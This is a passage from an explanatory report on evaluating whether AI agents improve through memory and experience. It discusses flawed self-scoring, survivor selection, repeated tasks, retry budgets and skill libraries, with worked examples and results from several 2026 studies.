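score = 0.3 + 0.1 × deliverables − penalties

with a maximum of 1. Without the penalties and the maximum, the correlation would be exactly 1, however useless the deliverables were. The figure of 0.939 shows only that the penalties and the maximum changed the scores rather little. To validate the formula, someone would need to compare the scores with a measure from outside it, such as the ratings of a person who read a sample of sessions without knowing their scores or dates.

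Another of Bob's posts from the same day, *Garbage In, Wrong Decisions Out* (2026), describes two errors in the scoring program. The program found deliverables only under numbered headings, which many of the session logs did not use. It also deducted points whenever words such as "timeout" or "deferred" appeared anywhere in a log, including in articles about timeouts. Bob corrected the errors and rescored 1,851 sessions. The average for infrastructure work rose from 0.090 to 0.563, and the average for writing from 0.196 to 0.549, while strategic work fell slightly from about 0.5 to 0.479. Strategic work had scored highest of the four types compared and now scored lowest. *Five Months of Data* doesn't mention the errors, so it is unclear which version of the scores its trend uses.

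Over the following weeks, Bob published several corrections. In April, *Not All Sessions Are Equal* (2026) reported that scores differed between types of work for reasons unrelated to how well the agent did. It introduced an adjusted score, which is the session's score minus the average for its type of work, plus the overall average. If a coding session and a strategic session both score 0.45, their adjusted scores are 0.47 and 0.26.

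Subtracting the average for each type of work removes most of the effect of the task mix, but it can also remove some real improvement. If Bob did most of its strategic work in February, after it had improved, the average for strategic work already includes the improvement, and subtracting that average hides part of the gain. Averages from a fixed early period, or from a copy of Bob without memory, would not have this problem.

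The differences between types of work were unstable. Bob had used 571 sessions to build a program that predicted scores, and *When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong* (2026) checked it against 1,296 recent sessions. The program had ranked Opus second-worst among the models and writing worst among the types of work, but in the recent sessions Opus was best and writing second-best. The post attributes the errors to small samples, since many of the program's estimates were based on only 10 to 30 sessions.

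*Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, May 2026) compared sessions in two harnesses, Claude Code and gptme, and found that the ranking reversed after accounting for the model used. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.615 and gptme sessions 0.553, but 63% of the Claude Code sessions used Opus, while 77% of the gptme sessions used cheap models. Among sessions that used Sonnet, gptme scored higher, 0.588 to 0.555.

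None of these posts withdraws the claim that the agent improved. *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* comes closest, with the remark "My session scores reflect tasks, not lesson quality". The lessons are notes that the harness adds to the prompt when certain keywords appear, so they appear mainly in certain kinds of sessions. The post suggests withholding some lessons at random so that sessions with and without a given lesson can be compared fairly.

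*What Actually Works in Agent Self-Improvement* reports about 4,400 sessions. An earlier version of the post said "1,300+" because it counted only one harness. To test the original claim about the trend, Bob or its developers could score every session with the same corrected program and publish the number of sessions and the average score for each month, type of work and model. Kitagawa's method would then separate the effect of changes in the mix of work and models from changes in scores within each group, but it would not account for changes in difficulty within a type of work.

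### When only the survivors reach the later tasks

An agent's earlier results can also determine which tasks it attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* covers 120 professional jobs, each with five levels and one assignment per level, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. Later levels build on earlier ones, so an agent that learned from its work might be expected to do better at them. The pass rates among agents that reached each level seem to fit this. When agents could revise each failed submission once, the median pass rate across 17 combinations of model and harness was 55% at the second level and 80% at the fifth.

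These rates cover only the jobs on which the agent had passed every earlier level. The median number of such jobs was 75 at the second level and 14 at the fifth. Seven of the 17 agents had fewer than ten jobs left at the fifth level, and one had a 100% pass rate based on two jobs. Across all 120 jobs, the median share of jobs passed fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth.

Selection alone can produce rising pass rates. Suppose half the jobs are easy and half are hard, and an agent passes each level of an easy job 90% of the time and each level of a hard job 30% of the time. The agent learns nothing, and all levels of a job are equally difficult. At the first level it passes 60% of the jobs. Three quarters of the jobs that advance are easy, so its pass rate at the second level is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. By the third level, 90% of the remaining jobs are easy and the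 pass rate is 84%. It rises to 88% at the fourth level and 89% at the fifth.

The benchmark's researchers also warn that the rising pass rates do not show that later assignments are easier, because the surviving jobs are a favourable selection and the agent brings experience from earlier levels. The later assignments look more demanding, since the average number of requirements per submission roughly doubles, from 19 at the first level to 37 at the fifth. Experience may therefore have helped a good deal, but the pass rates can't separate its effect from that of selection.

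Live pilots can lose their hardest tasks in a similar way. Customers who get a wrong answer from the shop's agent may phone next time, which leaves the agent with questions from people it has served well. Anthropic raises the same concern about its experienced users, because the sample did not include people who had tried Claude and given up. The shop can guard against this by following every customer from the first week and recording who stops using the agent and what they had asked.

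A benchmark can remove the selection by testing every job at every level. *Continual Learning Exam* lets evaluators start an agent at any level and supply the files that the earlier levels would have produced. They could take the 14 or so jobs on which an agent reached the fifth level and give a copy of the agent without its notes the same final assignments and files. Both would then face the same favourable selection of jobs, so that selection could not explain a difference in their pass rates.

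## Did the agent learn a skill, or meet the same tasks again?

If an agent outscores a copy without its notes on the same tasks, the notes help on those tasks, but the result doesn't show whether they would help on different ones. Suppose the shop's agent beats its copy by 20 points on 100 questions, 60 of which repeat questions from earlier in the pilot. The agent's notes may describe how the website works, or they may just contain the answers to those 60 questions. To find out which, the shop needs to know how each question relates to the earlier ones.

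### Kinds of repetition

Suppose the agent has stored the transcript of one successful task, in which it looked up the date of Mrs Chen's first purchase. The table shows how much this transcript helps with four later questions.

| Kind of task | Later question | What the transcript supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | When was Mrs Chen's first purchase? | The answer |
| New instance of a known template | When was Mr Okafor's first purchase? | Every step, with a different name |
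| Related task | How many orders did Mr Okafor place in 2022? | The way to the full order history |
| Unrelated task | Why was this gift card declined? | Nothing |

Exact repeats and new instances both count as repeats, because the solution stays the same apart from details such as the customer's name. On a repeat, the model only has to copy the old steps and perhaps change the name. On a related task, it has to recognise that the beginning of the transcript applies, stop copying at the right point and work out the rest. On an unrelated task, the transcript only takes up space in the prompt. An agent that stores transcripts can therefore get much better at repeats without getting better at anything else.

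Some harnesses copy old steps literally. *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Android phones that splits each task into sub-tasks and stores the taps and swipes that completed them. When a new sub-task has a similar goal and starting screen to a stored one, the harness usually replays the stored actions. The agent completed 66.4% of its tasks this way, compared with 41.0% without memory. When the harness compared only the goals, the success rate fell to 29.7%, so replaying actions in the wrong situation was worse than having no memory.

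Even a close match can mislead. In one of Mi and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the tasks due on a certain date. It took every action from memory and failed, perhaps because it had reused an old date. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how efficiently agents turn experience into lasting gains, also found that reusing stored material was associated with improvement but did not guarantee success. The agents' gains on the kinds of tasks they had practised did not always carry over fully to harder ones.

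Recall is still valuable where the work is repetitive. If 70% of the shop's questions are repeats, and stored transcripts raise success on those from 50% to 80%, the overall success rate rises by 21 points. Customers have no reason to care whether the agent worked out the answer or looked it up. The benefit depends on the share of repeats, so if only 20% of questions were repeats, the same transcripts would add six points.

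A claim of improvement should therefore specify which tasks it covers. The shop could say that its agent got better at kinds of questions it had handled before, which made up 70% of the pilot. The shop would need more evidence to say that the agent got better at customer service in general.

### Counting first encounters separately

A first encounter is a task that does not repeat any earlier one. The table shows an invented four-week pilot with 50 questions a week.

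| Week | First encounters | Repeats | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| 2 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| 3 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| 4 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The overall success rate rises by 24 points, but the agent does no better on new questions in week 4 than in week 1. The entire rise comes from the growing share of repeats. Some growth in that share is almost inevitable, because a shop's customers have a limited number of common questions. If they ask 50 kinds of question equally often, the chance that the next question is of a new kind falls to 36% after 50 questions and 13% after 100.

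The agent scored 80% on repeated questions, twice its score on first encounters. Its notes may have helped, but the questions repeated most often may also be the easiest. If a copy without memory also scored 80% on the repeats, the notes would have contributed nothing.

The success rate on first encounters can also stay flat even if the agent learned something general. Customers tend to ask the common questions early, so the kinds that first appear in week 4 are mostly unusual and may be harder. There are also very few of them, so the rate is uncertain. With 4 successes out of 10, the 95% interval is 17% to 69%.

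If the shop has replayed its questions in several random orders, it can largely avoid the problem of difficulty by comparing the agent's success on the same question in different positions. A question about a lost parcel may be the first of its kind in one replay and the fifth in another. The difference in success shows how much earlier examples of that kind help, though the agent will usually also have more notes on other subjects by the later position.

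*CLIN* (2023), an early study of an agent that learns through written notes, reported first and later attempts separately. The agent carried out science tasks, such as growing a plant, in a text simulation. When it moved to new environments, its earlier experience raised its score on the first attempt by 4 points, and further attempts there added 17. On new tasks, the first attempt gained 13 points and further attempts added 7. The total gains were similar (21 and 20 points), but in new environments most of the gain came only after the agent practised there.

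### Labelling each task by its closest predecessor

To separate first encounters from repeats, the shop has to compare each question with all the earlier ones and record how it relates to the most similar one. A pilot with 200 questions has 19,900 pairs, too many to check by hand. A program can list the five or so most similar earlier questions for each new one, and a person can then label the closest as an exact repeat, another instance of the same template, a related task or none of these. This person should not know whether the agent succeeded, and a second person should label a sample independently to check that the categories are clear.

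Wording alone is a poor guide to whether two tasks are similar. "When did I first buy from you?" and "How long have I been a customer?" share few words but need almost the same solution. "Can I return these boots?" and "Can I return these earrings?" differ by one word, but the answers may depend on different rules. The program should make two lists, one based on the request's wording and one based on the solution. For the shop, the solution includes the pages visited, the policy applied and the form of the answer. For a programming task, it might include the files and functions changed.

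The solutions should come from a person or from successful attempts by a copy of the agent without memory. The agent's own transcripts are less reliable. If the agent wrongly reuses an old transcript, it will take the same steps on two tasks that need different ones, and the tasks will look like repeats.

Once the tasks are labeled, the shop can report the number of tasks and the success rate for each kind in each period. It should also decide beforehand how to treat a question that the agent has attempted only once before, and failed. The question isn't a first encounter, but an agent that stores only successes has no record of that attempt.

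### Probe sets at increasing distance

The labels describe only the questions customers happened to ask. The shop could test more directly how far the agent's learning extends by using probe sets, which are fixed sets of test tasks that the agent never learns from. It could prepare 30 new instances of familiar templates, 30 related questions that combine familiar steps in new ways, and 30 questions on subjects the pilot did not cover. A set of exact repeats would show how well the agent recalls old answers.

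The agent should attempt every probe with the same frozen memory. A memory-free copy should attempt them too, since distant tasks are often harder for reasons unrelated to distance. Suppose the agent scores 80% on the nearest set and 45% on the farthest, while the copy scores 50% and 45%. Experience then adds 30 points on tasks close to those the agent practised and none on the most distant ones. A negative difference on the farthest set would mean that notes from earlier tasks were lowering the agent's score.

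*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made version of such a test, although its agents learn from human demonstrations instead of their own attempts. Each of its 160 tasks has an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use in a notification, which the agent learns from a text or a video. The agent is then tested in three ways. Replay restores the demonstrated situation exactly. Resample presents a new instance in the same application. Relocate keeps the goal and the rule but moves the task to another application with a different layout. The strongest agents could apply what they had learned in the unfamiliar applications, whereas weaker agents that learned the rule from a video lost most of their success on new instances, even in the same application. Testing with Replay alone would have made the weaker agents look much better at learning.

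The benchmark also has three versions of each rule, which require different behaviour in the same situation. An agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 76% of the computer tasks with a single rule, but it succeeded with all three versions on only 38%. The shop could run a similar test by changing the return period from 30 days to 14 on a test copy of its website and asking a familiar question about returns. An agent that repeats its stored answer instead of looking up the policy will give the old period.

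*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed probe set to follow an agent that teaches itself to program robots. The agent keeps a library of code skills and notes, and writes a control program that runs the robot without further help from the language model. In one run with Claude Opus 5, the agent explored simulated scenes of cluttered tables one after another. It chose its own practice because it did not know which tasks it would face. The team saved its program after 1, 11, 23 and 35 scenes and tried each version ten times on the same 44 tasks.

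The agent's success rate rose from 15.5% with the earliest version to 31.6% with the latest. On the 12 tasks set in scenes it had not yet explored, the rate rose from 5.8% to 22.5%, a gain that recall of those scenes cannot explain. The agent had improved its general routines, especially for grasping. In the unexplored scenes, the latest version averaged 52% on tasks that needed only routines that already worked elsewhere, but 1% on tasks that needed a routine never shown to work, such as taking an object out of a container. The result comes from one run with one layout per task, so another run might show a different gain, but it is good evidence that this agent learned something it could use in new places.

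Probe tasks can also leak into memory. Before some of their tests, Wang and colleagues searched the agents' libraries and found a hidden instruction, "Turn on the stove", word for word. Another library matched 10 of 40 hidden instructions in one group of tasks and 27 of 160 in another, so the team could not use that library. Before each test, the shop can likewise search its agent's memory for the wording and answers of its probes.

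### How far robot skills transferred

*SEAR* also tested programs written by Claude Opus 5 on tasks at four levels of similarity to the practice tasks. The scores below are average success rates on starting states the agent had never seen.

| Test | Success of code policies |
|---|---|
| New starting states of practised tasks | 87.8% |
| Practised tasks with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% |
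| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% |
| New tasks in a new simulator | 28.7% |

A code policy is a control program of the kind described above. The programs were frozen for the tests on practised tasks, including those with changed conditions. For new tasks, the agent first explored the new scenes without instructions or a grader, then saw the instruction and wrote a new program. The lower two figures therefore measure new programs written by an agent that had a library and some time to explore.

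The differences between the rows also reflect how hard the tasks were. All the tests in a new simulator used RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, where the agent scored 68.0% after practising the tasks themselves. The fairest comparison for the bottom row is therefore between 68.0% and 28.7%, a drop of 39 points. The new tasks in the same simulator came from two easier groups, on which practised programs averaged 93.1%, so the drop there was 60 points. By this measure, moving to a new simulator did not make transfer worse. Part of both drops is probably because the agent had instructions and graded feedback when it practised a task directly, but not when it explored.

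Programs practised on one group of household tasks succeeded about 90% of the time with hardware faults that left the main camera in place, such as worn gripper pads, because they located the object again before each movement. When the camera moved, success fell to 9% because the programs still used its old position. Reporting only the 66% average across all the faults would be accurate but would mislead almost anyone planning to use the robot.

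General skills transferred best. After practising with a bowl wider than the gripper, the agent wrote a skill for pinching an object by its rim, and 66 later programs used it. Solutions to whole tasks were rarely useful elsewhere. The four success rates do not show how much the library contributed at each distance. Measuring that requires comparison with the benchmark's separate runs without a library.

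### Ten successes in a row

The same researchers let agents practise each of five tasks on a physical robot for up to 12 hours. On four of the tasks, practice ended early if the agent succeeded ten times in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes, and the frozen program attempted each once. Six practice runs ended with a streak of ten, but only one of those six programs then succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in only four of them.

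The main reason is that the agents reset the table themselves after each attempt, so they also decided what they practised on. One task was to push a T-shaped block into position, which is harder when the block starts facing the wrong way. In a run by Claude Opus 5 that never reached a streak, only 10 of the 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 scenes staged by the operator. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to spell a word with letter blocks. When it scrambled the letters for practice, it never left one more than 0.48 metres from an arm. The operator placed a letter farther away in two of the ten staged scenes, and the program failed both.

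The agent could have avoided this failure by tilting the gripper 15 degrees. It had set itself a reach limit of 0.49 metres with the gripper pointing straight down, but the tilt would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial successes in the physical tests. In 87 of them, the robot stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident in practice. Since the practice scenes rarely tested such a rule, the agent had little reason to revise it.

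An agent that stops practicing after a streak may also have stopped because of luck. Opus succeeded in 68 of its 105 practice attempts at setting a cup upright before it reached its streak, and its final program then succeeded in four of the ten staged scenes. An agent with a constant 65% success rate would have about a 38% chance of getting ten successes in a row within 105 attempts. The program changed during practice, so the rate was probably not constant, but a streak that comes after so many attempts is much weaker evidence than ten successes in the first ten.

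A company would face the same problem if it let its agent write its own practice questions. The agent might answer ten in a row correctly because none of them involved a cancelled order or a misspelled name. Someone else should write the test and set the number of questions in advance.

### Repeated rounds of the same tasks

Many studies of agent memory run an agent through the same set of tasks several times and plot its success rate in each round. These curves show how much the agent improves on tasks it has already attempted.

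Mi and colleagues ran their phone agent through five rounds of AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 tasks in 20 apps, and describe this as a simulation of "repetitive daily tasks". With the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the agent with memory reached 66.4% in the fifth round. The agent without memory averaged 39.0% over its five rounds, with a high of 41.0% and no upward trend. The apps and grading therefore probably didn't become easier, so the comparison supports the claim that this memory helps with recurring phone tasks.

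The results show no sign that memory helped on tasks the agent was seeing for the first time. The agent with memory gained 29.4 points over the rounds, which puts its first round at about 37%, slightly below the average without memory. This is only a rough check, because the memory started that round empty and filled gradually. A better check would compare the two agents on the last 30 or 40 tasks of the first round, when the memory already held material from other tasks. A claim about new phone tasks would require testing the agent on tasks outside the original 116.

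*Darwinian Memory* also reports how often a success in one round was followed by a success on the same task in the next. For the smaller model Qwen3-VL-30B, this retention rate was 36.5% without memory and 84.7% with it. A high retention rate can look like proof that the agent remembers its solutions, but *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that it can arise without any memory. If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ in every round, independently of the other rounds, the expected retention rate is approximately

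Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

Suppose an agent with no memory passes half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its success rate is 50%, but its retention rate is (0.81 + 0.01)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 82%, because most of its successes are on the easy tasks. A retention rate therefore means little without the rate for a memory-free agent on the same tasks, which Mi and colleagues provide.

*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) follows an agent through many more rounds. PILOT is a harness in which one copy of a model supervises another while it works and saves useful procedures as skills. The researchers ran it repeatedly on Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks. With GLM-5.1, the pass rate began at 66.3%, and the best rate in 20 further rounds was 80.9%, a gain of 13 tasks.

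The published curve shows the best score so far, so it can never fall. If an agent learned nothing but its score varied between rounds with a standard deviation of three points, its best score in 21 rounds would average almost six points above its typical score. The starting score may also have been low. PILOT scored 71.9% in a separate test that started every task with a fresh harness, though the agent's instructions were somewhat different. Measured from that score, the gain is nine points instead of 14.6.

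Two rival harnesses used the same model, initial skills and instructions to save what they learned, and their best scores were 7.9 and 2.3 points above their first. They also benefited from repeated tasks and best-so-far scoring, so PILOT's larger gain suggests that it makes better use of practice on these tasks. But no harness started each round without its accumulated skills, so we can't tell how much of any harness's gain came from experience.

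The benchmark's grader also influenced which skills PILOT kept. The agents did not see the results while working, but after each round the harness kept new skills only from runs that had passed. The next round tested those skills on the same tasks. The library grew from 62 to 83 skills. The 21 new skills are too few to include a separate recipe for each of the 89 tasks, but more than enough to include one for each of the 13 additional tasks that the agent passed. Testing the final library on the two software-repair benchmarks used elsewhere in the paper could have shown whether the skills were more general.

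Repetition reduced the average number of tokens that PILOT produced per task by 42.9% between the early and late rounds. A company whose agent performs the same 89 jobs every week would welcome that reduction and the higher pass rate, whether or not the agent could do a new job.

### Building the relationships into the task stream

Researchers can design a task stream so that they know what the agent could carry over, instead of labelling tasks afterwards. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in a simulated physical world, has the agent complete two related basic tasks before an advanced one that combines their parts. *Continual Learning Exam* links different assignments in the same job through five forms of transferable knowledge. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and describes SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software problems from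 the same code repository in a sequence.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds of task stream. In a compositional stream, they choose earlier tasks so that part of the solution, some of the evidence or the workflow will be useful later. For example, an agent in a programming stream might first write a function that reads dates and later build a calendar that needs one. In a naive stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful. The tasks cover programming, online research and reasoning about language.

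The benchmark scores agents on a first pass through a stream of tasks, a second pass through the same tasks and a set of held-out tasks. These scores give evidence about three properties of a memory. Plasticity is the ability to gain from new experience, and it appears in the first pass if earlier tasks help the agent do better on later ones. Stability is the ability to keep what it has learned as new entries arrive. If the agent solves a task in the first pass but fails it in the second, later experience may have interfered. Generalisation is the ability to use experience on tasks outside the stream, which the held-out set measures.

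The second pass repeats exactly the same tasks, so a higher score may reflect only recall. A lower score is more informative, because having seen every task before should give the agent an advantage. The agent can also fail by chance on a task it solved before, so evaluators need to compare the change in score with the variation between two passes without memory.

Shu and colleagues found that memory designs differed more clearly in plasticity on compositional streams than on naive streams, which did little to separate good designs from bad ones. Gains from memory were often small on naive streams and held-out tasks, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A team that tests its agent only on a compositional stream may therefore overestimate how much memory will help in ordinary work, where useful connections between tasks can be rare.

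An agent that can learn may also show no gain because its tasks have nothing in common. If the shop's agent doesn't improve over 40 questions, the shop could give it a short stream of questions with a known connection before concluding that it can't learn. For example, five questions that require the full order history could be followed by five that combine that history with the returns policy. If the agent's notes don't help even then, the problem is probably the memory or how the agent uses it.

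## Did the agent learn, or only try more often?

An agent can also complete more tasks because it gets more tries at each of them. Suppose it has a probability p of completing a task on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.3, this comes to 30% for one attempt, 51% for two and 66% for three. If the shop allowed its agent one attempt per question in the first week and three in the second, the success rate could more than double without the agent learning anything.

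The formula applies to one task at a time, and it overstates the benefit of retries if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the agent always fails on half its tasks and completes the other half 60% of the time, so that its average is again 30%. Three attempts then raise its success rate to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%, well below the 66% the formula predicts from the average. The shop can't calculate what retries add from the average success rate alone, so it has to measure it.

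### Three scores for several attempts

When an agent makes several attempts at each task, evaluators can score it in three ways. The first-attempt score counts the tasks it completes on the first try. The any-attempt score, often called pass@k in benchmarks, counts the tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The best-selected score counts the tasks on which a successful attempt is picked by a rule that doesn't use the correct answer.

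The 66% above is an any-attempt score. A customer gets only one answer, so the shop can reach that figure only if it has a way to identify the right one. Suppose a checking program accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the shop sends the first answer it accepts, or the third if it rejects all three. The best-selected score is then 50%, compared with a first-attempt score of 30% and an any-attempt score of 66%.

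A poor rule for choosing among attempts can make three attempts worse than one. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested models that write database queries. GPT-4o scored 0.527 for similarity to a reference when it wrote one query. When it could write three and the system took the first that returned any result, it scored 0.467. The system usually accepted the first of the three, which the model wrote at a more random setting than the single query, so the randomness may account for much of the drop.

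### Budgets that grow unnoticed

Allowing a fixed number of retries raises the agent's success rate throughout the pilot but doesn't make it rise over time. The success rate does rise over time if the number of retries allowed grows during the pilot, often because somebody made a sensible change.

| Budget | How it might grow in the shop's pilot |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The harness starts to rerun sessions that end in an error, or staff resubmit questions the agent got wrong |
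| Time and steps | An engineer raises the limit after seeing sessions cut off |
| Tokens | A new setting lets the model reason for longer before it answers |
| Human hints | Staff learn to word requests more clearly, or correct the agent halfway through |
| Feedback | The agent gains access to a checking program and revises its answer until it passes |

A higher step limit alone can help more than a memory. *Hippo* compares several agents on WebArena, most of them limited to 30 steps. With all four models, a memory-free agent limited to 50 steps scored higher overall than *Agent Workflow Memory* and *ReasoningBank* did with 30. It beat the memory-free agent limited to 30 steps by only 0.9 to 2.9 points, but many of the gains that researchers report for memory are also small.

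An agent that decides when to retry can change how many attempts it gets. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), agents could return to items they had failed. One agent retried 13.0% of its failures, and another, with a different kind of memory, retried 34.6%. The study excludes retries from its main score and reports them separately. The retries added 0.9 to 4.9 points and did not change the ranking of the memory designs.

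### Notes compared with plain retries

Researchers can separate learning from repeated attempts by giving a memory-free agent the same number of attempts as the agent being tested. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that write notes about a failed attempt and read them before trying the same task again. All versions of an agent shared the same first attempt. If it failed, the memory-free version started over, while the others first wrote notes using one of three published methods. Every version had up to six attempts and stopped at its first success.

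On 100 shopping tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 39% with plain retries and 55% with a note-writing method called Reflexion. The 95% interval for this 16-point gain was 8 to 25 points, so the notes clearly helped. But with GLM-4.7-FlashX, plain retries solved 50% and Reflexion 46%. None of the three methods beat plain retries in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A fourth method, Bai and colleagues' own, beat plain retries in all six, although two of the gains were small enough to be chance.

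In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini had five attempts at each of 100 questions that require combining several facts. Without notes, the agent went from 36% after the first attempt to 50% after the fifth. An agent that reread its notes before every new attempt went from 36% to 49%, so its improvement is not evidence that it learned from them.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found much the same for teams of agents. They took 536 failed attempts at web tasks and allowed up to three new attempts at each. Plain reruns fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes fixed 4.3%, and having a separate agent criticise the failed answer fixed 3.7%. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. No version of the agents found the weather records, but in a plain rerun the agents guessed 30% from general weather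 patterns, and the grader accepted it.

More precise feedback worked better. Luan and colleagues also replayed each failed attempt up to a suspicious step, gave advice about that step and let the agents continue. A single intervention of this kind fixed 20.2% of the failures. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) also reports an agent that learned from its mistakes and beat plain retries in three domains with a similar or smaller number of attempts. But the count of attempts leaves out the computing time spent on reflection and training, so the total budgets were not equal.

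### One long session or three short ones

*SEAR*, the study of agents that write programs for robots, separates several of these effects. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a fixed time to write and test a program for each simulated task. The limit was two hours on RoboLab, the hardest of five groups of tasks, and one hour on the others. They compared three ways of using this time:

- one long session, starting with an empty library of skills and notes
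- the best of three separate attempts, each with a third of the time and an empty library
- one long session with the library that the agent had built up on earlier tasks.

In the second case, they kept the program that scored highest on a set of practice scenes and graded it on new ones. The result is therefore a best-selected score. Let B be this score, V the score of the long session without a library and L the score of the long session with one. Then

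L − B = (V − B) + (L − V)

The first bracket, the session term, is the gain from using the time in one continuous session. The second, the library term, is the gain from inherited experience. The table gives average success rates on RoboLab in percent and the two terms in percentage points. It omits a fifth model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, because its library runs stopped partway.

| Model | Median time to first success | Best of three (B) | Long session (V) | With library (L) | Session term | Library term |
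|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 min | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 min | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 min | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 min | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 | −2.8 | +2.0 |

With its library, Kimi-k3 scored 45.5 points higher than the best of three short attempts, but more than half of that gain came from the longer session. Only the gain from the library measures the effect of experience, because it comes from comparing scores on the same task, under the same time limit, with and without accumulated memory. This comparison doesn't count the time the agent spent building the library on earlier tasks.

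The retry formula helps to explain the session term. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt of length t produces a working program, and let T be the total time. If a program either works or doesn't, and the agent can tell which, the long session wins when

p(T) > 1 − (1 − p(T/3))³

If a third of the long session's time is too short for any attempt to succeed, three attempts of that length have no chance of success, and neither would a hundred. If each short attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the long session has to succeed more than 66% of the time to do better than three independent short attempts.

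The results mostly fit this. On RoboLab, where a short attempt lasted 40 minutes, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash typically had their first success within that time, and both did slightly better with three short attempts than with one long session. The other models needed about an hour or more, and they scored 5 to 24 points lower when the time was split. The largest difference was on LIBERO-RIG, a group of household tasks with hidden hardware faults. A short attempt there lasted 20 minutes, but Opus typically needed 28 to get its first success. It scored 96.7% with one long session and 30.6% with three short ones.

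Time to first success does not fully explain why long sessions did better. On the tasks with hardware faults, GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded within 11 minutes, yet the long session still beat three short ones by 5 points. Some short attempts also failed because the agent submitted no program. Kimi-k3 submitted one in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts on RoboLab, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. Wang and colleagues had not told the agents their time limit, and an agent that knew it might have submitted something in time.

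The budgets were matched in hours, but feedback and token use could still differ. The agent could submit work for grading up to eight times per attempt, so three short attempts could get more feedback than one long session. How the winner was chosen also mattered. GPT-5.6-sol submitted about twice as often as any other model, and its selected RoboLab programs scored 6.6 points lower on new scenes than on the practice scenes used to select them, while Opus's showed no drop.

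Wang and colleagues instead allowed three full-length sessions per task, three times the original budget, and kept the program with the best practice score. Success on RoboLab rose by an average of 15 points over a single session. The gain would have been 17 points if they had chosen the programs in hindsight, by their final scores. Of the five models, only Kimi-k3 gained more than that from its library.

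### When an inherited library helps

Wang and colleagues measured the library term for 25 pairs, each combining one of five models with one of five groups of tasks. The term averaged 12.0 points where the model succeeded on 30–80% of tasks without a library, 3.0 points where the model succeeded on fewer, and 0.9 points where it succeeded on more.

A model with a success rate above 80% has few failures left to correct. Below 30%, a model produces little worth saving and seldom reuses what it has saved. DeepSeek-v4-flash used library code in only a fifth of its RoboLab programs, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills just once. A model between those rates can collect useful routines and still fails often enough to need them. For example, one of Kimi-k3's programs kept failing to pick up a banana because the gripper closed at the wrong angle. With the library, the model reused a routine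 from an earlier banana task that found the banana's long axis and gripped across it, and the new program succeeded in all ten test scenes.

The evidence for the lower boundary is weak. Only two of the 25 pairs fall below 30%. Kimi-k3 on RoboLab, which gained 21.8 points, is just above the cutoff at 30.1%, and including it would raise the lower group's average gain from 3.0 points to about 9. The evidence for the ceiling is stronger, because none of the eight pairs in the upper group gained more than about five points. If the shop's agent already answers 90% of questions correctly, a pilot is unlikely to show much benefit from its notes.

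The time limit also affects how much a library seems to help. After half an hour on the practice scenes of the hardware-fault tasks, Opus had reached 96% with its library and 75% without it. After an hour, both versions were at about 96–97%. The shop should therefore test with the time limit its agent has in normal service.

A library can lower an agent's score even in the middle range. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library and 42.4% with its own, a drop larger than the variation between its three runs. Its library consisted mostly of ways to locate objects, with few checks on whether the gripper had a firm hold. The agent reused numerical settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene.

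Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries that other models had written. It scored 55.7% with Kimi-k3's library and 60.6% with Opus's, each over three runs of all 105 tasks. The model could benefit from a good library but hadn't built one itself. If an agent gains nothing from its own notes, its operator could give it notes from another agent or a person before concluding that the agent can't use notes.

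### Who writes the notes and who uses them

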